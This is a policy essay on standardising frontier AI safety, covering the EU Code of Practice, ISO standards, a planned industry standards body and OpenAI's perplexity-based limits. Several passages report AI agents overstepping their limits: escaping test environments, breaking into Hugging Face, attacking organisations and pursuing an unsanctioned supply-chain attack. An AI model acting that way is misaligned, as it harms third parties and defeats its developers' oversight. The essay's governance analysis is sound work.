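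One premise of the 2024 paper, that frontier systems then posed limited risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and national security, is out of date. Granados Hernández lists an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, among recent AI scares. In October 2026 AISI published an investigation of an incident of its own, in which the model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain. Such events make a good standard more urgent, but they don't improve the available tests.

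### The Collingridge dilemma

The general argument against deciding early is much older than language models. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

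The second half of the dilemma is a reason to hurry, though people often cite the first half as a reason to wait. Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct. As Genus and Stirling explain, he asked how long it would take to discover a mistake and how much it would cost to correct (the "control cost"). He preferred options with low fixed costs and wanted several technologies available at once so that society did not depend on one. He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by studying similar past decisions, even when they knew little about the technology itself.

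By these criteria, a number written into a statute is a poor choice for a fast-moving technology because Parliament has to act again to change it, and a test that expires after a year is better. The dilemma is therefore a stronger argument against rigid standards than against early ones. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions and notes that Collingridge himself criticised it and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable.

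### Lock-in

An early choice can outlast its reasons through what economists call lock-in, in which people stay with an inferior technology or standard because each of them would lose by switching alone. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the typewriter keyboard the standard example. The inventor of an early typewriter rearranged the keys to stop its metal arms from jamming, which led to a layout close to today's QWERTY. By the 1890s other machines had solved jamming in other ways, but the industry was settling on QWERTY.

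David gave three reasons why the industry settled on QWERTY. A typist's speed depended on a memorised layout, so typewriters and typists had to match. The more typists learned QWERTY, the cheaper it became for an office to use it. And retraining a typist was expensive, while manufacturers could change keyboards cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

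Other economists dispute this account. *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a history article, cites an experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no examples of people in a market staying with an inferior product. Spulber (2008) rejects the idea that lock-in justifies government action, because he doubts that governments choose better than markets. David replied to his critics in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the policy lessons are subtler than they had presumed. Spulber's objection barely weakens the case for delay, because someone who distrusts official choices between technologies has a further reason not to want one made early.

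Even if lock-in is rare, an early choice can be wrong while it lasts. *Standardization and Experimentation* (Choi, 1994) models when to standardize. Two users choose between two incompatible technologies, and nobody knows how good either one is until someone has used it. The users can agree on one technology at once, or each can try a different one for a period. If they try both, they learn the value of each, and either user can then pay to switch.

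Suppose each of two technologies is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 per period, independently of the other. Compatibility is worth 2 per period to each user, and switching costs 6. If the two users agree on a technology at once, each can expect 5 + 2 = 7 per period, or 14 over two periods. If they experiment by trying one technology each, each can expect 5 in the first period. There is a 50% chance that both technologies prove to have the same value, in which case neither user switches and the average in the second period is 5. Otherwise the user with the bad technology switches and gets 6 while the other gets 12, an average of 9. The second period is therefore worth 7 on average, and experimenting is worth 12 in total, so it is better to agree early. But if compatibility is worth only 0.5, agreeing early gives 11 and experimenting gives 11.25.

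AI safety standards gain relatively little from compatibility, which weakens one of the main reasons for agreeing on them early. It also weakens the comparison with QWERTY, because a company can adopt a better safety test without waiting for its rivals. Lock-in could still happen if auditors train on one test, companies build software to run it, or a law cites it by name. Something similar happened with pressure vessels, where ASME took thirty years to lower a safety factor that it had admitted was partly due to ignorance.

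Choi's model leaves out the people a bad product might injure during the experiment. Those people are the main concern of a safety standard, so the model's arithmetic isn't enough to decide whether to wait.

### False assurance

A standard that fails to reduce a harm can still persuade people that someone has dealt with it. This false assurance can leave them worse off than they would be with no standard, because they may stop taking their own precautions.

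Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous in use, and that a test passes 80 per cent of both the dangerous models and the safe ones. The certifier issues 80 certificates, 8 of them to dangerous models. One certified model in ten is dangerous, the same share as before the test. A hospital or an insurer might reasonably rely on the certificate, but would learn nothing from it about whether the model is safe.

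This could happen with bias tests. Roberts and Ziosi distinguish bias within a language model, which it picks up from its training data, from bias that arises when people use it. They cite a paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. If that holds for a given model, a certificate of low bias within the model is poor evidence of how fairly a product built on it will treat people. Treating bias as a problem of accuracy has a similar weakness. A hiring program could predict past managers' choices equally well for men and women, and so pass a comparison of accuracy, while repeating those managers' prejudices.

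A respected scientific limit can mislead people too. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's example of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge used the case to show what can happen when a few experts dominate a field. AI faces the same risk if only a few people design the tests and most of them work for the companies whose models they test.

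The danger that a certificate will mislead buyers applies to old standards as well as new ones, and it is a reason to be careful about what a certificate covers. A certificate that a named version of a model passed a named test on a given date is less likely to mislead than a general mark of safety, though buyers may still assume it covers more than that.

### The costs of waiting

All these arguments apply more to detailed specifications than to process standards, which can outlast any particular test. Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to write process standards now. The Tony Blair Institute paper went further, supporting binding duties on large developers to manage risks and report on them. People who hold this view therefore disagree less with those who want to standardise risk management than the word "premature" implies.

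While detailed rules are delayed, people bear whatever harm a good standard would have prevented. Developers and their customers also build up habits, software and staff around their own methods, so each has more to lose by moving to a common one. Choi found the same pattern in his model, where users who had experimented switched too seldom afterwards. A user who switches bears the whole burden of switching but receives only part of the benefit, so two users may stay incompatible even when they would jointly gain from a change. Seen this way, the many separate safety frameworks that AI companies now publish are useful experiments, but they may become harder to merge each year.

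Those who favour delay can reply that an early standard prevents harm only if its test works, and the test in the steamboat law of 1838 did not. A bad rule might also damage the work that would lead to a better one. When Ilott spoke, AISI had no power to demand access to models before release, and developers submitted them voluntarily because they wanted to know about any dangers, as Hersey reported. The Tony Blair Institute paper warned that a rushed law could spoil that cooperation and soon be out of date.

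This reply is strong only where nobody has a good test. The same authors wanted the British bill to take account of emerging recommendations on protecting model weights from theft, a problem where there is long experience in computer security to draw on. They were willing to move sooner on that than on capability or compute thresholds. Their argument is consistent with standardising protection against theft in some detail now and leaving tests for less familiar dangers open to frequent revision.

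## The view that risk management can be standardised now

The case for standardising risk management now is that its steps outlast any particular test. A test of hacking ability may be out of date within a year, but the developer will still have to decide beforehand which result on its replacement would stop a release. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have used much the same steps for decades on technologies with little in common. Regulators could therefore require AI developers to follow these steps today and let the tests and thresholds change as needed.

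Some of the people who hold this view also contributed to the case for waiting. Marta Ziosi, who conducted the fifty interviews together with Roberts, later helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice and is the first author of *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. The second author, James Gealy of the French non-profit SaferAI, edits some of the formal standards now being prepared. The agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence of a wide consensus than if different people had written them.

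Shanghai AI Lab (2025) used a similar procedure in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* to test 18 models from American, Chinese and French developers for seven kinds of risk. It judged the models against two kinds of limit, called yellow lines and red lines. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development or release. The lab knew the American companies' policies, so it did not develop this approach independently. But its list of risks differs from the European one (it includes collusion between AI agents, for example), and the same steps worked for both lists.

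### Company policies compared with formal standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners published in October 2025, goes through the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI step by step. The main standards it considers are ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI.

The frameworks' most serious weakness was how they linked test results to judgements about risk. The formal standards call for estimates of likelihood and severity, which the frameworks mostly leave implicit. It is also unclear whether a given level represents the same risk across different dangers. A company's fourth level for chemical and biological weapons might represent a much larger risk than its fourth level for automated AI research.

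The standards also call for companies to search broadly for risks and record what they don't know, whereas most frameworks start from a fixed list of catastrophes. Under the standards, top management is responsible for risk, a separate body oversees it, and the company must provide enough staff and money. Most frameworks are vague about resources or leave them out.

The frameworks have practical features that the general standards lack. Microsoft looks first for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs a deeper assessment only if it finds them. Google tests its models with the kind of software that users are likely to connect to them. Meta uses its thresholds to decide whether to stop development, withhold the model or release it. OpenAI provides for stress tests by outsiders. Some companies also have procedures for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not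 explicitly cover.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* recommends combining the two. For example, a developer might have a threshold at which a model can help a novice write working ransomware. The developer would keep that threshold, but also estimate how many extra attacks to expect and how much damage they would do. It would explain why it chose that threshold and how uncertain the estimate was. It would also list the possible decisions in advance, then assess the risk before and after adding safeguards.

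This comparison covers only published documents, and companies may do more internally than they publish. It also does not measure whether companies with better documents cause less harm. The formal standards have a long record in other industries, but mostly with products whose use is known.

### The EU Code of Practice, step by step

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice already largely combines the two approaches. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full risk management process for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The drafters expected the duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*,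 the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

Each developer first writes a safety framework that describes how it will carry out the process, and reviews the framework at least once a year. The Code specifies the procedure in some detail but leaves much of the substance to the developer.

| Step | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Four named risks, and a structured search for others | Which other risks count, and how each might come about |
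| Analysing risks | Up-to-date tests, and an estimate of probability and severity | Which tests to use, and whether to give the estimate in numbers or words |
| Accepting or rejecting risks | Measurable tiers, a safety margin, and no release while a risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is, and what is acceptable |
| Adding safeguards | Safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
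| Preventing theft | A minimum level of attacker to resist, and a list of measures | Substitutes that achieve the same purpose |
| Reporting | What each report contains and when it is due | The argument that the risk is acceptable |

The first named risk is that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The others are large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. The developer must also look for other risks, including those to health, safety and fundamental rights.

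The Code requires tests for these dangers to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and practice, but it doesn't name particular tests. Developers therefore have to adopt better methods as they emerge, even if nobody amends the text. At a minimum, testers must be able to get as much out of the model as the criminals they are worried about could, and the Code gives 20 working days as a suitable period for most tests. Qualified outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed or the developer has searched and failed to find anyone.

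Elsewhere the Code requires only "appropriate" measures, and following best practice can be enough. The Code defines best practice as what the developers of these models accept among themselves as working best, so they have a good deal of influence over what it requires of them.

To decide whether to release a model, the developer divides each named risk into tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the current model has not reached. The developer then compares the model with the tiers, allowing a margin in case the tests missed something or a safeguard fails. It can release the model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

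It is much more specific about the theft of a model's weights. The developer must be able to resist at least a team comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, as well as threats from its own staff. The listed measures include 256-bit encryption and checking at least every six months who has access. People who consider most detailed standards premature were also willing to act early on protection against theft.

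Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

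The public sees much less of this. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the Code for requiring developers to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Two developers who both comply

Suppose developers A and B each plan to release a model that they worry will help inexperienced criminals attack small companies with ransomware. They run the same experiment, in which novices try to break into a copy of a small company's network. Without a model, 2 per cent succeed, compared with 12 per cent using either developer's model with its safeguards in place. Both developers add a safety margin of 5 percentage points in case real criminals get more help from the model than the novices did, which brings the figure to 17 per cent.

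Developer A's framework rules out releasing a model if more than 10 per cent of novices could succeed, while developer B's limit is 20 per cent. B could therefore release a model as dangerous as one that A holds back.

If 1,000 novices make a serious attempt each year, 20 would succeed without a model and 170 with one, on the cautious estimate. Those 150 extra attacks are above A's limit of 80 but below B's limit of 180. A may believe that small companies could not cope with more than 80. B may reply that most victims keep backups and recover within days. Better evidence about backups could narrow the disagreement, but A and B might still disagree about how many attacks are tolerable.

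A and B can both comply with the Code if they set measurable tiers, justify them, apply the margin and report to the AI Office. A also needs a higher tier that its model has not reached. The AI Office could challenge B's limit as inappropriate, but the Code contains no agreed figure to compare it with.

Writing the limit down in advance still restrains both companies. CSET considers this critical because it stops a developer from adjusting its tolerance to suit a release, though this slightly overstates the restraint, since the Code lets developers revise their frameworks. If A raised its limit to 20 per cent after seeing the result, it would have to record the change and the reasons for it, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. A could instead improve its safeguards until no more than 5 per cent of novices succeeded, which would meet its original limit with the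 margin included.

### Who signed and what the EU can enforce

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Commission and a board of national representatives have confirmed that following the Code is adequate for this purpose. A company that does not sign the Code has to show compliance in some other way.

The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for formal European standards. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of following the Code when it describes it as such a presumption. B could follow every step and still be found to have done too little to reduce a risk.

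*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Code may still affect models sold outside Europe, because a developer is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe just to avoid following the rules elsewhere.

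The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It prefers to discuss problems with the developer first, and may use these powers if discussion is not enough. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company can also be fined for refusing a request for information, The Next Web reported. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

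The first major case may concern tests that went wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

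The Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. But the Act exempts research activities, and some legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during tests. If they are right, the parts of the Code that apply before a model's release may be hard to enforce.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the next standards

An auditor certifying a company to ISO/IEC 42001 checks that it has an AI policy, has made people responsible for carrying it out, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews its own performance. The company defines which of its activities the certification covers. Risk management is only one component of the standard, and the certificate does not mean the auditor has found any particular model safe. A and B could both be certified despite their different limits. ISO/IEC 23894 deals with AI risk more fully, but it is guidance and has no requirements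 to certify against.

Newer projects deal more directly with models and their risks. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the announcement of a discussion held in May 2026, describes three that Gealy was working on at the time:

- ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers benchmarks for language models and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Gealy was its editor.
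- CEN and CENELEC are preparing a European standard on AI risk management, which Gealy was co-editing. It is mainly for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. The EU has postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the European standards have had delays of their own.
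- An ISO/IEC project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications was still a preliminary work item. ISO and IEC use this category for subjects that are not yet mature enough for the later stages, and set no target dates for them.

The status of the third project gives some support to the view that the subject is not ready for a detailed standard. The first project is a better way to judge the view that it is ready, because a committee may be able to agree on how to run and report a test without agreeing on what score is safe.

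### Paperwork and what it might be good for

A common objection to process standards is that they reward paperwork. A company can write down its roles, limits and reasons without changing much about how it builds or releases models. For instance, METR, which evaluates frontier models, published a free safety framework template, drawn mainly from the Code, with sample wording and sections for the company to complete (METR, 2025). METR does not present the template as an ideal framework. It could help a small developer cover everything, but a careless developer could fill it in with little thought.

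Some of the Code's examples of a healthy safety culture are also easy to record, such as a company telling staff every year about its whistleblower protection policy. The company can prove that it sent the message, but this is poor evidence that anyone would feel safe reporting a problem. Another example, an anonymous survey of whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, is harder to satisfy with a document alone.

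OpenAI had signed the Code and obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before its agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a company can have both and still lose control of a test. The procedures may still be useful, because they may have prevented other incidents and the certificate may not have covered research.

Defenders can reply that the records developers keep under the Code will help people write firmer standards later. The committee behind the American boiler code drew on decades of other people's experience, and AI has little such experience on record. Developers that follow the Code must keep their test methods and results, their reasons for accepting a risk, and accounts of serious incidents. If A and B do this for several years, and novices using B's model turn out to cause 500 extra attacks a year instead of 150, the AI Office will have good grounds to reject B's estimate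 and perhaps to propose a common limit.

The Code's chairs make a similar point in their statement in the Future of Life Institute edition. They expect the AI Office to receive "unique information" about how developers manage risk, and they say the chapter could be a starting point for global standards. They are judging their own work, but their claim about the information is plausible, because no other outsider sees such reports from several competing companies.

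Whether the records lead to better standards depends on how comparable they are and who can study them. The Code lets one developer estimate a risk as a percentage and another call it "moderate". Investigators may be unable to tell which model a criminal used, or whether the criminal used one at all. Standards committees and outside researchers will not see most of the reports unless the AI Office publishes what it learns from them. The chairs also thought the Office had too few people in 2025. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow the frontier of AI development.

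## The view that developers should write the standards and keep revising them

The AI Office's shortage of staff is part of the case for letting developers write the standards. A frontier developer employs the people who trained the model, and they work with it for months before anyone else sees it. They know which tests have become too easy for the model, which safeguards failed in trials and what has gone wrong inside the company. An official who relies on published results learns these things late or not at all.

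The other argument for this view is that developers can revise standards quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and formal standards bodies are slow too. A body with its own engineers could replace a failed test within weeks.

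Outsiders with good access can find things the developer missed, so the claim that only developers know enough is too strong. OpenAI, for example, reports that testing by American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements in its systems. But outsiders depend on the developer for access.

### The groups developers have set up so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on how to put a safety framework into practice, covering tests for dangerous abilities, thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. The reports pool what the member companies have learned, which is hard for anyone else to do. But they do not commit the members to a common threshold, and no company has to follow them.

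The Appia Foundation, launched in June 2026 and hosted by the Linux Foundation, focuses on what an assessor should check. Its planned specifications would be open to everyone and cover models, the infrastructure they run on and the products built on them. OpenAI hopes this will make evidence reusable. For example, a hospital buying a chatbot could rely on an assessment of the underlying model and pay only for tests of what the vendor added.

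That works only if the first assessor describes what they did in enough detail. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI asks assessors to disclose the exact system they tested, the tools it could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. This would make results easier to compare, but it doesn't establish which results should stop a release.

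### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful models before their public release. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected most of the money to come from industry, because the organisation would need first-rate engineers and a great deal of computing power. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes him as wanting tests that are "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

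OpenAI confirmed in September that it was discussing the idea with Anthropic and Google. Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They provisionally called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It was still a plan in early December, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people involved.

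The companies first wanted a partnership with the government. According to a Chinese account of the talks (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the White House drafted an order to create one. The effort stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. Their decision to proceed alone is therefore weak evidence that they think supervision is unnecessary.

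According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also work out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice and decide who is qualified to audit a developer.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it has the resources to keep up. The group also had not settled who could join. The authority would define which models count as "frontier", and the group did not expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open models. The authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

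The largest gap in the plan is the authority's powers. The standards would be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said how the authority would enforce them.

The choice of leaders may show how independent it will be. The people under discussion included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the science office in the Biden White House. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI but also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

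### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, the fullest recent statement of what OpenAI wants developers to agree on. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have their own reasons to want the best systems. But they think humanity has to keep control of its future, and that this requires a limit on how far AI gets ahead of people.

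They propose two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each capability threshold.

The first principle goes beyond most safety frameworks, which restrict a model because of something dangerous it can do or tends to do. Altman and Brockman would also restrict a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals match its makers' intentions. In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) reports their argument that such a system could still be so far beyond human understanding that nobody could control it.

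For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman propose monitorability as the safeguard, meaning that people can reliably keep track of what a model is doing. They want the rules to be shared so that a cautious company does not fall behind its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that Altman and Brockman describe the competitive disadvantage as real.

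To decide when a model has reached a threshold, they would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose the model predicts four words and gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. The average uncertainty is the same as if there were 2.8 equally likely words at each step. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

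In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues for using perplexity because a model's abilities mostly come from training it to predict a very large body of text. A test of hacking or biology becomes useless once models reach a perfect score, which does not happen with perplexity. Perplexity may also be a better measure than the number of training operations, a point made by someone at METR whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a compute threshold does not measure.

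But perplexity is hard to compare between companies because their models break text into pieces differently. If another model split each of the four words in two and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be the eighth root of 64, or about 1.7, even though it predicted the passage no better. Developers would have to agree on a unit and a text, and keep that text out of their training data. Faisal reports that Pachocki accepts that comparison is difficult and that perplexity misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published scores also come from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can check them.

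If developers nevertheless agreed that nobody would train a model below a perplexity of 5 on some text until its monitors caught 99 per cent of planted attempts at sabotage, they would have a usable rule. OpenAI has not proposed either number or anyone to check them. As Constantin points out, it does not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it, and it leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair so far, because a limit that has no starting value and may be loosened does not yet rule anything out. It could become a real limit if rival developers agreed on the first number.

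### Where Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) mainly called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's, to check that each company keeps its safety commitments. Hassabis's proposal focuses on testing before release.

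The three proposals would address different risks. A company that slowly built something vastly smarter than people over twenty years would satisfy a rule about pace but break OpenAI's rule about level. A company that went from weak models to nearly human ones in six months would break the rule about pace but satisfy OpenAI's. A test before release could stop either company from selling a dangerous model, but it would come too late to prevent harm during the developer's own research, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

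They also differ on what governments should do. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. Anthropic was also delaying the main training of its next models by at least six weeks. Faisal correctly observes that OpenAI's statement, published hours later, does not mention government, but this is misleading about the company's position. In September, OpenAI had called for national and international standards that match, common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The company also backs a bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to admit outside evaluators.

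Altman and Hassabis supported Amodei's call to slow down, and all three men's companies were working on the same standards body. But the companies have not publicly agreed on a measurement, a first threshold or the point at which a company would have to stop.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation, funded by American brokerage firms, that writes and enforces rules for them. It inspects the firms, and it can fine or expel a firm or bar an individual broker from the industry. It is a natural model for people who want expert rules without a new government agency.

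FINRA's authority comes from federal law. In 1938, Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act to let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates the securities markets. Nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public now has to belong to FINRA, so a firm that loses its membership generally can't stay in business.

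The SEC also supervises FINRA. To make a new rule, FINRA files a proposal, which the SEC publishes for comment and can reject. Some routine changes take effect at once, but a disputed one can take about eight months. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

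The planned authority would have none of this behind it. If it found that a member had released a model without the required tests, it could publish the finding or expel the member, but the company could keep selling the model. No agency could strike down a rule that suited the authority's founders. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms and a board with more people from outside the industry than from within it. An authority with three founders would depend heavily on each of them, and any one could weaken it by threatening to leave.

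A private body can influence safety without FINRA's legal powers. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects and grades plants, and the companies' chief executives see how their plants compare with others. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership, which gives companies a strong reason to stay. But INPO also has the backing of a federal regulator that can close a plant, and every operator knew that another accident anywhere could shut down every plant. AI companies may come to fear a disaster at a rival in the same way, but so far they have much less reason to expect that it would stop their own business.

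Supervision would slow the authority somewhat. Still, eight months for a disputed rule is less than half the 18 months that even a quick ISO standard takes, so a body like FINRA could keep much of the speed its supporters want.

### Companies writing their own rules

A company that helps write a test has an interest in making it one that its own models will pass, and may also prefer rules that are expensive for its rivals. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules, but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect.

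Supporters can answer that nobody proposes leaving all the checking to developers. Amodei's evaluators would come from outside, and the new authority would set qualifications for independent auditors. Elon Musk has suggested that competitors test each other's models, including those of several leading Chinese companies. A rival would have good reason to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to show a rival an unreleased model.

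These arrangements help with checking, but developers still have a conflict of interest when they write the rules. An honest auditor can still pass a dangerous model if the threshold is lenient. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She said they also need agreed measurements, a way to tell others when a model fails, and a requirement that the company fix the problems they find.

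Manufacturers also helped to write the American boiler code, so industry involvement does not make a standard worthless. But they shared the committee with outsiders, and state governments decided whether to adopt the code. The new authority could likewise include outsiders by giving votes to insurers, customers and independent scientists. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the approach, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public worry.

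### Smaller and open-weight developers

Meeting a standard often costs a small company about as much as a large one. A $5 million assessment would take 0.05 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent at one that earns $50 million. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had already warned that high fixed costs and scarce computing power make it hard to enter the AI market. Analysts think the new authority could add to the problem, according to a Chinese newswire article, 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026).

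The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to the most capable models, and a company that can afford to train one can afford to have it tested. This is reasonable as long as the threshold rises with the technology. Small companies would reach a fixed threshold within a few years as training became cheaper. Customers might also start asking every supplier for the authority's approval, even those whose models didn't need it.

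A standard might require developers to watch for criminal use and cut off the accounts responsible. OpenAI can do this because people reach its models through its own servers. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so however much they spend, they cannot monitor or cut off people who run the models on their own computers. If only companies with closed models write the standard, they may require such monitoring without considering what an open developer could do instead, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

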